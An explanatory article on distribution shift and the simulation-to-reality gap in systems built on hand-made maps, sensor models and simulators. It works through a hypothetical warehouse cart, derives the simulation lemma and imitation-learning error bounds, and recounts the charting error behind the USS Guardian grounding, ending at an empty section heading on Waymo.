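# Distribution shift and the simulation-to-reality gap in systems built on maps, sensor models and simulators

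## What a hand-built world model is and how it can differ from the world

A hand-built world model, or hand-built dataset, is a description of the world that people specified, surveyed or assembled before an automated system began to use it. Driverless cars use high-definition road maps (HD maps), which record lanes, road edges, crossings and signals, typically to within centimetres or decimetres. Ships follow electronic charts, missiles fly to coordinates from a target list, and many robots train in a simulator before they operate in a real room. These systems all act on an encoded world, the world as the dataset describes it, but their actions take effect in the deployed world, the real surroundings where they are used. Where the two differ, a system can work exactly as designed and still do the wrong thing.

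Researchers in two fields study this difference under separate names. In machine learning, it is called distribution shift, which means that the data a system receives in use differs statistically from the data used to build it. Roboticists use the term reality gap for the difference between a simulated environment and the real one. The terms overlap, but neither fits the simplest case very well, where a map shows a wall in the wrong place.

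### Maps, sensor models and training environments

A hypothetical delivery cart carries parcels from warehouse shelves to a packing station. It relies on three hand-built datasets: a map, a sensor model and a training environment. All numbers in this example are invented.

The map is a floor plan. A surveyor measured the aisles, and a technician entered the coordinates of every wall, rack and door. While it works, the cart continually uses the plan to choose a route and to find its position by matching its laser readings against the walls on the plan.

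A sensor model is a formula or program that gives the reading a sensor should report in a given state of the world. For the cart's laser rangefinder, the reading equals the distance to the nearest surface plus a random error with a standard deviation of 2 cm. An engineer took the 2 cm from the manufacturer's datasheet and confirmed it in a bench test. The cart applies the formula to every scan. If the plan puts a wall 4.00 m ahead and the laser returns 4.03 m, the difference is ordinary noise. A return of 3.10 m means something is standing in the aisle or the cart has miscalculated its position.

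The training environment is the simulator in which the cart learned its driving policy, the rule it uses to choose actions based on what it observes. *Physical AI* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) lists four ingredients of a simulator: rules of motion, a model of what the sensors would report, a set of starting situations and tasks, and a test of whether an attempt succeeded. People may build the simulated world by hand, reconstruct it from scans or generate it with a program. The cart's simulator has the same friction coefficient, 0.6, at every point on the floor.

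The cart doesn't use the simulator once it is deployed. If the floor plan shows a door in the wrong place, a technician can correct one line of the plan overnight. The simulator's friction value of 0.6 can't be corrected this way, because the cart doesn't store it. The value is reflected only in the distances at which the policy learned to brake, and changing those requires retraining.

The cart could instead learn its model while operating, drawing its own plan as it drives and estimating the friction from each stop. Such a model keeps up with changes along the usual routes but contains nothing about an aisle the cart has never entered. Faults in a learned model can also be harder to locate. *Physical AI* compares hand-written physics engines with simulators that a neural network has learned from data. Engineers can usually trace an error in the engine to a parameter, a missing mechanism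 or a numerical setting. An error in the network is spread across its weights, so engineers have to rely mainly on measurements of the physical system to check it. This is less of a problem for simple learned models such as a floor plan, which anybody can inspect. A system can also combine the two approaches by starting from a stored map and correcting it as it operates.

### Four kinds of mismatch

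A hand-built dataset can be wrong when recorded, out of date, incomplete, or used outside its scope. Each of the cart's datasets can fail in all four ways.

| Mismatch | Floor plan | Laser model | Simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong when recorded | The surveyor entered a 2.1 m aisle as 2.4 m | An engineer typed 2 mm of error in place of 2 cm | The floor had a friction of 0.5 from the start |
| Out of date | Staff moved a rack after the survey | Dust on the lens has raised the error to 5 cm | Two years of traffic have polished the floor |
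| Left out | The plan has no entry for a low pipe | The formula has no term for glass, which lets the beam through | The simulated floor is never wet |
| Used outside its scope | Managers send the cart into a yard that nobody surveyed | The cart works in a foggy cold store, and the bench tests took place in clear air | The cart hauls 200 kg, and training stopped at 50 kg |

How a difference between the plan and the building can be found depends on which of the four kinds it is. A tape measure exposes the misrecorded aisle on the day the plan arrives. The moved rack passes the same inspection because its entry was correct at the time. Its record is stale, meaning that it was correct when made but no longer is, and only a later inspection can reveal this. An omission such as the pipe can go unnoticed through repeated inspections that compare each entry with the building, because it has no entry.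 To find it, someone has to start from the building and look for what the plan lacks. For simulators, *Physical AI* similarly distinguishes errors in parameters, which calibration can fix, from errors of structure, which it cannot. For example, no choice of parameter values can repair a model that omits the twisting of a cable.

Use outside the scope is unusual because everything in the dataset can still be true. Hodge, Paterson and Habli explain in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) that engineers build a system for an operating domain, the set of places and conditions in which they intend it to work, and that their safety claims hold only there. In their example, a Chinese sign is outside the operating domain of a traffic-sign detector built for the European market. A rare sign that appears in only a few training images can be inside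 the domain, but if the detector never learned it, that is an omission by the builders. They add that in complex surroundings it is not simple to notice when a system has left its domain.

These categories describe how a mismatch arose, so the cart's behaviour alone does not show which category applies. A rack missing from the plan blocks the cart in the same way whether the surveyor overlooked it or staff installed it after the survey.

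### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Distribution shift concerns frequencies, where the four mismatches concern particular entries and their history. Suppose that one part of the cart's software takes a laser scan, x, and returns a label, y, which is either "clear" or "blocked" for the aisle ahead. Engineers fitted it to scans from the spring for which they knew the right labels. Write p(x) for how often each scan occurs, p(y) for how often each label is correct, p(y|x) for the probability of a label given a scan, and p(x|y) for the probability of a scan given a label. The joint frequency of scans and labels then splits in two ways:

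p(x, y) = p(y|x) p(x) = p(x|y) p(y)

The three standard types of shift follow from this identity, as *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) explains. In each type, one factor changes while the other stays fixed.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) does not. If the warehouse moves its racks closer together, short distances, which were rare in the spring, now fill most scans. Each scan still means the same thing, but the software may be inaccurate on these scans because it was fitted mostly to others. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and run at night. For a traffic-signal controller whose input is the number of vehicles in each lane, a change in traffic volume is enough to cause covariate shift, according to *The Distribution Shift Problem in Transportation Networks using Reinforcement Learning and AI* (2025).

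In label shift, p(y) changes and p(x|y) does not. Suppose 10 per cent of aisles were blocked in the spring and 40 per cent are blocked in December, but blocked and clear aisles each produce the same distribution of scans as before. One ambiguous echo occurs in 30 per cent of scans of blocked aisles and 5 per cent of scans of clear ones. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an aisle with this echo was blocked in the spring was 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.045), or 40 per cent. In December it is 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.03), or 80 per cent. Software that returns "clear" when the probability of a blockage is below 50 per cent was right about this echo 60 per cent of the time in the spring. With the same laser and code, it still uses the spring estimate of 40 per cent in December, so it returns "clear" and is wrong 80 per cent of the time.

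Concept shift is a change in p(y|x). For example, if the warehouse replaces its steel doors with plastic strip curtains, a flat return across the aisle that used to mean a closed door now means a curtain the cart can drive through. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks this as the hardest shift for any method that learns from examples, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between inputs and labels.

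The echo example also shows that a changed p(y|x) is not enough to identify concept shift, since label shift raised it from 40 to 80 per cent. Label shift is identified by an unchanged p(x|y). Papers classify shifts differently. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* applies the term "concept shift" only when p(x) stays the same, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) requires only that p(y|x) change, and the taxonomy in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) has a category called "other shift" for any shift that fits no definition.

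The inputs alone also cannot show which shift has happened. The ambiguous echo made up 7.5 per cent of scans in the spring and 15 per cent in December. Label shift explains the doubling, but so would a covariate shift in which the new rack spacing produces the echo more often and 40 per cent of echoes still come from blocked aisles. The cart should stop at the echo under label shift and drive on under covariate shift. Tasche (2023) states the general result that joint distributions with the same input frequencies cannot be distinguished using inputs alone, so an analyst has to add a constraint, often an assumption about causes. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls covariate shift the natural assumption where x causes y. In the warehouse the blockage causes the echo, which favours label shift, but someone still has to check the aisle to confirm it.

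### The reality gap and the performance gap

The cart's movements affect what it meets next, whereas a program that labels scans has no influence on the next scan, so roboticists use a fuller description for the cart. The *state* is everything about the cart and its surroundings that affects what happens next, such as position, speed, load and the grip of the floor. An *action* is a command the cart can issue, such as a braking force. The *transition* rule, T, gives the probabilities of the next state given the present state and action. An *observation* is the sensors' output, and the observation model, O, gives the probabilities of observations given the state. Because the cart can't access the state directly, it uses its observations to compute a probability distribution over states, and its policy turns that distribution into an action.

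Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, use these terms to define the two main components of the reality gap:

Dynamics gap: G_dyn = E[ D( T_sim(· | s, a) ‖ T_real(· | s, a) ) ]

Perception gap: G_perc = E[ D( O_sim(· | s) ‖ O_real(· | s) ) ]

D is any measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and E is an average over the states s and actions a that occur in the real environment. To estimate the dynamics gap for one state and action, an engineer would put the real cart and the simulated cart in the same state, give both the same braking command and compare where they end up. To estimate the perception gap, the engineer would put both carts in the same spot and compare their laser readings.

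Other papers draw similar distinctions. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) separates observation mismatch from interaction mismatch, and *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) attributes the perceptual part of the gap to object positions, which a simulator supplies exactly but a real robot must estimate from noisy sensors. *Physical AI* adds two gaps that the formulas leave out. A distribution gap exists if every simulated trip starts from the charging dock but real trips start anywhere. An objective gap exists if the simulator counts a delivery as complete half a metre from the packing station, where no worker can reach the parcel.

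The performance gap belongs to a particular policy. Let J(π) be the return of policy π, the total reward it can expect to collect, with later rewards counting for less. Then, in the definition of Aljalbout and colleagues:

Performance gap: G_perf = | J_sim(π) − J_real(π) |

The performance gap means little without the real score. A cart that never leaves its dock, for example, delivers nothing in simulation or in reality, so its gap is zero. Because the gap is an absolute value, it also does not show whether the policy did better or worse in reality.

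A large reality gap can produce only a small performance gap. If the cart is travelling at 2 m/s and brakes as hard as the floor allows, it stops in v²/(2μg) metres, where v is the speed, μ the friction coefficient and g the acceleration due to gravity. With the simulator's friction coefficient of 0.6, the cart stops in 34 cm. If the real coefficient is 0.3, it needs 68 cm. A policy that starts braking a full metre from the packing station and then creeps up to it completes its deliveries both in simulation and in reality, even though the simulated stopping distance is half the real one.

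If the real friction is instead 0.55, the cart stops in 37 cm, and the simulated stopping distance is only 3 cm too short. A policy that learned to save time by braking 36 cm from the station stops in time in simulation but hits the station on every real trip. Training makes this outcome more likely than chance would, because a reward for speed pushes the braking point as close to the station as the simulated friction allows. Aljalbout and colleagues warn that a policy can score well in simulation by exploiting such inaccuracies. They consider an exact copy of the world neither achievable nor necessary for successful transfer.

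Work on learned models supports the same conclusion. In *Mismatched No More*, Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues (2021) observe that small mistakes in critical states can mislead a policy, but a model with large errors can still yield a good policy if those errors are in states the policy never visits. In *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) report that a model's predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the actions chosen with it. The argument does not depend on who or what made the model, so it should also hold for hand-built models. In addition, an early error can carry a system into states where the next error is larger.

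*Automated Creation of Digital Cousins for Robust Policy Learning* (Dai, Wong and colleagues, 2024) compares robot policies trained only in simulation to open the door of an IKEA cabinet. One policy trained on a digital twin, a faithful virtual copy of that cabinet, and succeeded in 100 per cent of simulated trials but 25 per cent of real ones. Another trained on "digital cousins", different cabinets with a similar layout of handles and doors, and succeeded in 94 per cent of simulated trials and 90 per cent of real ones. Training on the twin and the cousins together gave success rates of 92 per cent in simulation and 95 per cent on the real cabinet.

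With 20 real trials per policy, the difference between 90 and 95 per cent is a single trial, but the difference between 5 and 18 successes is unlikely to be luck. Dai and colleagues did not measure the reality gap of either simulator. The twin was the closer copy by construction, but both had errors in sensing and modelling. They hypothesise that training on a wider range of scenes helped the policy cope with those errors. Variety alone does not explain the result, since wider random changes to the twin's pose and scale raised real success only to 55 per cent.

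## How an error in the model becomes an error in behaviour

In the braking example, the wrong friction value led to the collision in a single step, but most automated systems have several stages. Perception identifies surfaces and objects from sensor readings, and a position estimate places the system on its map. Prediction then estimates what will happen next, a planner chooses a course, and a controller turns the course into movement. An error in a hand-built dataset can enter at any stage, and later stages can shrink or enlarge it.

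### From a wrong map entry to a wrong movement

Suppose the cart's floor plan puts the end wall of an aisle 19.70 m from the entrance instead of 20.00 m. (All numbers about the cart are again invented.) The packing station, which the plan shows in the correct position, stands in front of this wall. When the cart is 15.00 m along the aisle, its laser correctly measures 5.00 m to the wall, and perception matches the reading to the correct wall on the plan. The error first appears in the position estimate, which puts the cart at 14.70 m because that is 5.00 m from the wall on the plan.

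The cart has a second estimate from counting wheel turns, which gives 15.00 m with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A common way to combine two estimates is to weight each by the inverse of its variance. The laser's standard deviation is 2 cm, so it gets 96 per cent of the weight, and the combined position is 29 cm wrong. If the engineer had added an allowance of 30 cm for errors in the plan, the laser would have received 10 per cent of the weight and the position would have been only 3 cm wrong. Averaging a hundred scans cuts the laser noise to 0.2 cm but doesn't correct the position, because the cart compares every scan with the same misplaced wall. A gate, which rejects readings too far from the expected value, might discard the laser reading even though the reading is correct and the plan is wrong.

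Most of this error goes no further than the prediction stage. If a worker is walking towards a crossing in the aisle, the cart has to predict which of them will reach it first. At 2 m/s, a 29 cm error changes the predicted arrival time by about 0.15 seconds, which rarely matters if the cart gives way whenever the two arrival times are within a second of each other.

Planning can enlarge an error because it means choosing between alternatives. If the floor plan lists a 79 cm gap as 77 cm and the cart needs 78 cm, the planner rejects the gap and sends the cart on a 60 m detour. At the packing station, the 29 cm error makes the cart brake 29 cm too late. The cart still stops in time if its policy is to start braking 1 m away, but it hits the station if its policy is to start 36 cm away.

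The controller can still prevent the collision if the cart measures its distance to the front of the station directly and uses that measurement, rather than the plan's coordinates, to decide when to stop. But new errors can also arise during control. Aljalbout and colleagues give the example of a battery whose voltage drops under load, which reduces the torque the motors can deliver. Simulators rarely model this, so a policy trained in simulation may command accelerations that the real motors can't produce.

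In this example, the error shrinks at any stage that has a safety margin or a measurement independent of the plan. Two errors can also cancel. If the surveyor had shifted both the wall and the station by 30 cm, the cart would have stopped almost exactly in the right place. A technician who later corrected only the wall would then have made the cart stop 30 cm short.

New observations do not guarantee that a robot will correct an error. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) examines robot policies that learned by imitation and issue several actions at a time. The experimenters injected an error into an action and compared finishing the sequence with replanning from a new observation. Replanning often stopped the deviation from growing but rarely shrank it reliably.

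### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma gives an upper limit on the combined effect of all errors in a model's transition rule. Kearns and Singh published it in 2002 in work on how a learning system should explore. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, note that the original version assumed a limit on the error in each transition probability, and later work replaced this with a limit on the error in the whole distribution over next states. The derivation below uses the later form.

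Under a fixed policy, the cart moves from state s to state s′ with probability P(s′|s) in the real world and P̂(s′|s) in the simulator. Rewards lie between 0 and Rmax and are the same in both. A reward n steps ahead is multiplied by gⁿ, where g is the discount factor, so the total discounted reward cannot exceed Rmax/(1−g). V(s) is the policy's expected total discounted reward from state s in the real world, and V̂(s) is the same quantity in the simulator.

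The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. Suppose it is at most e between P and P̂ in every state. Each value equals the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

V(s) = R(s) + g Σ P(s′|s) V(s′)

V̂(s) = R(s) + g Σ P̂(s′|s) V̂(s′)

Subtracting the second line from the first removes the reward. Adding and subtracting g Σ P̂(s′|s) V(s′) then splits the difference into two parts:

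V(s) − V̂(s) = g Σ [P(s′|s) − P̂(s′|s)] V(s′) + g Σ P̂(s′|s) [V(s′) − V̂(s′)]

The first part is the effect of one wrong step. It misplaces at most e of the probability, and the best and worst places to end up differ in value by at most Rmax/(1−g), so this part is at most g·e·Rmax/(1−g). The second part carries forward whatever gap exists at the next state. If Δ is the largest gap between V and V̂ in any state, this part is at most gΔ. Therefore:

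Δ ≤ g·e·Rmax/(1−g) + gΔ, which gives Δ ≤ g·e·Rmax/(1−g)²

With g = 0.99, Rmax = 1 and e = 0.001, the bound is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001, or 9.9, out of a maximum value of 100. An error with a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step can therefore reduce the total by almost a tenth. One factor of 1/(1−g) reflects how long the consequences of a wrong step can last, and the other reflects how many steps could go wrong. With g = 0.9, which gives later rewards much less weight, the same e gives a bound of 0.09 out of a maximum of 10, less than 1 per cent.

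Lobel and Parr show that the bound is too pessimistic for large errors. The standard proof counts a further e of the probability as misplaced at every step, even after some of it has already gone astray. Keeping track of what remains, they obtain a smaller limit for Rmax = 1 and exact rewards:

Δ ≤ 1/(1−g) − 1/(1−g(1−e))

For e = 0.001 this gives 9.0 instead of 9.9. For e = 0.02 it gives 66, whereas the original formula gives 198, which is useless because the maximum is 100. No smaller limit can hold in general, because they construct a case that reaches it. For example, suppose the cart earns 1 per step forever in the simulator, but in the warehouse it has a one-in-a-thousand chance at each step of falling off the loading dock, after which it earns nothing. Its value is 100 in the simulator and 91 in reality.

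The actual loss can be much smaller than a worst-case bound. For the cart that starts braking a full metre early, e is large but the loss is small. To use the bound, the engineer also has to find a value of e that holds in every state, including states the cart will never reach.

Total variation also ignores distance. If the simulated cart always stops in 34 cm and the real one always stops in 37 cm, the two outcomes never coincide, so e is 1 and the formula gives 9,900. A difference of 3 m would give the same number. For positions, speeds and other continuous quantities, Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, prefer the Wasserstein distance, which accounts for how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

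### How small mistakes compound

For a task with a fixed number of steps, the limit grows roughly with the square of that number. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, found the same growth for a policy that imperfectly copies an expert in an unchanging world.

Suppose the cart learns to steer from recordings of a human driver. It makes T decisions per trip (T here is a number of steps, not the transition rule), and each step has a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the cart's action differs from the driver's, averaged over the situations in which the driver was recorded. According to a theorem restated in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010), the cart's expected total cost exceeds the driver's by at most T²ε. The chance of at least one mistake during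 a trip is at most Tε, and in the worst case a mistake raises the cost of that step and every later one to 1, which adds at most T to the total. For T = 100 and ε = 0.001, the limit is 10. If each mistake affected only the step on which it occurred, the expected extra cost would be at most 0.1.

The difference arises because ε is measured only in the places where the driver went. A careful driver keeps to the middle of the aisle, so the recordings contain no example of steering away from a rack 10 cm to the left. One small mistake can take the cart that close to the rack, where its next action is unreliable. A wrong friction value or a misplaced wall in the model can also take the cart off the recorded path, even if it copies the driver perfectly.

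Some problems do show this growth. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Kääriäinen (2006) in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. If the program's error rate is 0.001 when it receives the correct previous item, their formula gives about 4.7 expected mistakes over 100 steps when the program has to use its own previous output.

In other problems, a mistake does less damage. Ross and colleagues measure this with a number u, the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. In a wide aisle, the driver straightens the cart within a few steps, so u is small. Beside the loading dock, no driver can undo the fall, so u can be as large as the number of steps left in the trip. If the policy's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε, which grows in proportion to T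 when u stays small.

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is designed to achieve a low error rate in the situations a learned policy reaches when it drives. The first policy learns from an expert's own trips. It then drives, and the expert supplies the correct action for each situation it reaches. The developers add these examples to the earlier ones, train a new policy on all of them and repeat. The guarantee of a low error rate requires an expert who can supply the correct actions and a type of policy that can fit the combined data.

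In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a policy steered a kart using a small version of the screen image, on a track the kart could fall off. When the policy learned only from a human expert's laps, adding more laps did not improve it, because most of them were very similar. With DAgger, the policy no longer fell off after 15 rounds of about one lap each. In Super Mario Bros., the policy that learned only from the expert often got stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped from a distance and the data did not cover what to do right next to an obstacle.

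Later work has narrowed the claim that plain copying has to scale badly. The T² theorem starts from a known error rate, whereas Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, asked how many demonstrations a policy needs. They proved that this number need only grow in proportion to T if the training penalises a policy by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's action. The result assumes that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, and that the learner uses one rule throughout the trip and can represent the expert's behaviour. Without further assumptions about the policies, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot do better. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the researchers found that copying did not get worse on longer tasks once they adjusted the scores for length.

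Whether the learner can represent the expert matters in practice. If the driver slows down for wet patches that the cart's laser cannot detect, no policy based on the laser can copy the driver. *To Distill or Decide?* (2025) reports that errors grew strongly with task length for plain copying and less for DAgger. It suggests that this kind of mismatch may be the cause, more than a shortage of data.

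When actions are continuous, as steering angles are, the error can grow faster than the T² theorem suggests. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that it can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that appear harmless. If the system is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can rule this out. These are again worst cases, and the walking robot of Foster and colleagues, which also had continuous actions, showed no such growth. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning* also proves that copying avoids exponential growth if the expert's data are sufficiently spread out, which for the cart would mean recording some trips that start close to the racks.

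Developers still use DAgger, often in a variant where a human decides when to take over. *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026) explains that constant switching between policy and expert makes the system oscillate, so the expert has difficulty giving useful corrections. *InfraVLA* (2026) lets the policy drive a navigation robot until the robot strays a set distance from the demonstrated path. A supervisor then takes over from that point or shortly before it, and only the way back to the path goes into the training data.

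When DAgger is used in a simulator, it collects corrections only for the situations the policy reaches there. If the simulated floor has more grip than the real one, the data will contain few examples of a cart that has slid too far.

### How optimisation exploits a simulator's errors

The simulation lemma applies to a fixed policy. But developers usually choose a policy because it scored well in the simulator, which favours policies whose simulated scores overstate their real performance.

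Suppose 100 policies each succeed on 70 per cent of real trips, and the simulator's score for each is off by an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the highest score will average about 70 + 2.51 × 5, or 82.5 per cent. The policy with that score will still succeed on only 70 per cent of trips in the warehouse. With 10 policies the highest score would average 77.7 per cent, and with 1,000 it would average 86.2. Running more simulated trips would not help, because the errors come from the simulator and not from chance on individual trips.

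Choosing a policy by its simulator score can still be worthwhile if the policies' true success rates differ. If those rates also vary with a standard deviation of 5 points around 70 per cent, the highest-scoring of 100 policies will score about 88 per cent in the simulator and succeed about 79 per cent of the time in reality. That is 9 points better than an average policy, but also about 9 points below its simulated score.

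Lobel and Parr show that, in the worst case, the policy that scores best in a model falls short of the truly best policy by twice the simulation lemma's limit, because the model's estimate may be too low for the truly best policy and too high for the chosen one. With g = 0.99 and e = 0.001, that shortfall is 18 out of 100.

Assuming that errors are independent understates the problem, because a training algorithm changes a policy step by step to raise its simulated score rather than choosing from a finished list. This is how the cart learned to brake too late and some robots learned to slide along simulated walls. Unlike a random scoring error, a flaw in the simulated physics can keep raising the score for as long as training continues.

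Dann and colleagues tested a way to build simulators that resist this. They treat it as a contest in which one side looks for the policy whose simulated and real values differ most, and the other adjusts the simulator to reduce that difference. In practice, they reward a data-collecting policy for reaching places where the simulator predicts badly, then retrain the simulator on what it finds there. They compared this with a simulator trained in the usual way, on data from a policy pursuing the task's own reward. They gave each method one million steps in the "real" environment, then trained a new policy only in the finished simulator.

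Policies from the adversarial simulator came close to the best possible real score in all four control tasks, while those from the comparison simulator failed to achieve meaningful performance in three. The two methods differed in both how they collected data and how they fitted the model, so the result does not show how much each difference contributed. Both simulators were learned, and the "real" environment was itself a physics simulator. The experiment therefore supports the general mechanism but does not estimate how often it occurs with hand-built simulators and physical robots.

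### Average error and local error

Developers often summarise the quality of a map or simulator by its average error. Whether this number predicts safety depends on where the error is.

Two floor plans of a warehouse with 100 junctions can both have an average error of 2 cm, even if every junction is 2 cm out of place on the first, while on the second 99 are exact and one is 200 cm out of place. A cart with 10 cm of clearance passes every junction safely with the first plan, but with the second it hits a rack whenever it relies on the plan at the misplaced junction. If one trip in twenty goes through that junction, 5 per cent of trips fail. If the junction is the only way to the packing station, every trip there fails.

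An evenly spread error can be less safe than a concentrated one. With a clearance of only 1 cm, the first plan causes trouble at every junction and the second still at only one. Either plan can be the safer one, depending on the clearance, so the average error doesn't predict safety. The largest error, 2 cm in the first plan and 200 cm in the second, distinguishes the two, but it doesn't show whether the cart ever uses the bad junction.

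A better average gives more weight to places the system visits often. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) gives a version of the simulation lemma that replaces the worst error in any state with the average error over the states and actions the policy visits in the model. Its constant is twice as large, but an error in an aisle the policy never enters no longer affects the bound.

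These weights are only valid for the policy that produced them. Suppose the floor plan shows an open passage where the building has a locked door. If no cart has used that route, an average weighted by last month's trips gives the error no weight. A new planner that looks for shorter routes may send every cart to the locked door because that route is 40 m shorter on the plan. Dann and colleagues express the problem with a coverage constant, a limit on how much more often a policy may visit a state than the data do. If the policy reaches a state that is absent from the data, no finite constant exists and their guarantee no longer applies.

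One of their demonstrations closely resembles the single bad junction. A simulated agent must cross a plane through a small gap in a wall, where a strong wind pushes it downwards. Data from random movements rarely covered the gap, and the first simulator predicted the wind there badly. After the adversarial method directed more sampling to that area, the simulator reproduced the wind correctly.

They also compared average and local error on five control tasks, using training data that under-represented sensitive regions such as ground contact and joint limits. For a pendulum, the adversarial method raised the average prediction error from 0.055 to 0.076 but cut the error in the sensitive regions from 0.178 to 0.081. Anyone choosing by average error would have picked the simulator with more than twice the error where accuracy mattered most. In the other four tasks, the method reduced both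 errors, so choosing by average error would have given the right simulator.

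## Maps that were wrong when they were made

The misplaced wall on the cart's floor plan was one wrong number. On larger maps, few entries come from someone who measured the object in person. The makers of sea charts, road maps and aviation databases combine satellite images, older surveys, vehicle recordings and lists published by governments, and each source can introduce its own errors. Official records describe such errors in detail in cases involving a US Navy ship, a driverless car and an airliner, though the map was only part of the cause in each.

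### How errors enter a map

A map's accuracy is limited by how accurately its makers knew where their instruments were. A mapping vehicle's sensors measure where a kerb is relative to the vehicle, and software uses the vehicle's estimated position and heading to place the kerb on the map. If the position is off by 50 cm, everything the vehicle records from that spot is misplaced by 50 cm in the same direction. If the heading is off by 1 degree, a kerb 10 m away is misplaced by 17 cm and one 50 m away by 87 cm.

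*Impact of Localization Errors on Label Quality for Online HD Map Construction* (2026) examines how localization errors affect models that learn to draw maps from sensor data. Ordinary vehicle fleets could supply almost unlimited recordings for training, with labels taken from an existing HD map. But if a vehicle's recorded position is wrong, the labels don't line up with what its sensors recorded. The researchers trained a model on labels they had distorted in various ways, and they scored it separately at different distances because heading errors displace distant map elements most.

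Extra recordings do not remove an error they all share, as with the cart's repeated scans of the misplaced wall. If one source supplies the data for a whole area and its stated location is wrong, everything in the area is shifted together on the map. The distances between neighbouring objects stay correct, so nothing looks odd.

An entry can also be in the right place but lack a property the system needs, such as whether a road's edge is a painted line or a solid barrier. And two accurate records can use the same name for different things.

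### The misplaced reef and USS Guardian

USS Guardian, a US Navy minesweeper, ran aground on Tubbataha Reef in the Sulu Sea on 17 January 2013, local time. The crew abandoned ship without loss of life, and the Navy later dismantled the vessel. Its digital charts came from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), whose Maritime Safety Office presented an account of the charting error that June. According to that presentation, *Digital Nautical Chart (DNC) Discrepancies, Immediate Actions and Way Ahead* (Chartier, 2013), the agency's paper chart showed the reef in the correct position. Its general digital chart, drawn at a small scale for the open ocean, closely matched the paper one, but the more detailed coastal chart misplaced the reef by 7.7 nautical miles (14.3 km). The presentation lists a specification of 250 m for coastal charts. If that figure refers to position, the error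 was 57 times as large.

A navigator normally changes to a more detailed chart when approaching a hazard. Here, that meant exchanging a correct position for a wrong one.

The error came from an attempt to improve the charts. Nextgov's *How a Misplaced Reef on a Digital Chart* describes letters from NGA director Letitia Long explaining that charts of the area before 2008 had contained phantom islands. The agency used commercial satellite images to correct them, but one image had incorrect location data. Chartier dates this to 2009 and adds that nobody checked the result across all of the office's products. A comparison with the paper chart would have revealed the discrepancy.

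In 2011 NGA obtained survey data with the correct position. Staff updated the general chart but not the coastal one. Long attributed the omission to human error and a failure to follow procedure. Again, nobody compared the charts, and the agency kept supplying the wrong position for about two years after it had the correct one.

The Navy's investigation put the primary blame on the crew. In U.S. Pacific Fleet's *USS Guardian Grounding Investigation Results Released* (2013), Admiral Cecil Haney, the fleet's commander, concluded that the ship's leaders and watch teams would have seen the danger in time if they had followed sound navigation principles. He cited a "lack of leadership" and said the watch team had disregarded visual and electronic cues and alarms in the hours before the grounding. He also noted that they had ultimately relied on the inaccurate charts to plan and follow the route.

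The crew had several ways to discover the error. They had conflicting digital charts of the reef, and Nextgov reports that the investigation blamed the grounding mainly on their failure to reconcile the charts. They did not check the reef's position against a list of lighthouses. People on the bridge reported flashes from a lighthouse on the reef, but the crew kept relying on GPS and the electronic charts. The light has a visual range of 15 nautical miles, according to Chartier, nearly twice the chart error. Military Times' *Minesweeper's loss was preventable* (2013) reports that the crew also ignored a seaman's recommendation to change course to keep out of a restricted zone. In April 2013 a rear admiral relieved the commanding officer, the executive officer, the assistant navigator and the officer of the deck of their duties.

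GPS alone could not have exposed the mistake. It gave the ship's position, but the danger depended on the ship's distance from the reef, and the reef's position came from the chart. The lighthouse was useful because it stood on the reef itself.

NGA then searched its other charts for similar errors. By 19 January, according to U.S. Pacific Fleet's *USS Guardian Grounding Investigation To Include Faulty Chart Data* (2013), it had reviewed more than 150,000 square nautical miles around the reef and found nothing else. The agency also searched by type of source. Of its 3,731 chart libraries, which cover 116 million square nautical miles, 798 used imagery. Reviewers identified 81 areas that needed detailed review, found discrepancies in 25 and judged that 7 libraries had navigationally significant errors. One covered the Sulu Sea and six covered Chile, where Long said the southern coast was charted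 about 7,000 m out of place.

The Chilean error also came from commercial satellite imagery, but it was on the other side of the Pacific, so a search of the surrounding waters could not have found it.

The reviewers were looking for faults that came from imagery, so they excluded the 2,933 libraries compiled without it at the first step. Seven out of the remaining 798 is a rate of 0.9 per cent. Seven out of all 3,731 is 0.19 per cent, but this is not an error rate for the charts as a whole, because other faults, such as a misread depth from an old survey, could have gone unnoticed.

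After the review, the Navy told its ships they could keep navigating with the digital charts, along with standard seamanship practices. NGA suspended its use of data derived from Landsat satellites pending further investigation. It also began developing a production database under the heading "one Feature One Time". The name suggests staff would store each feature once, so that a correction like the one in 2011 would reach every chart.

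### The missing road edge in Waymo's map

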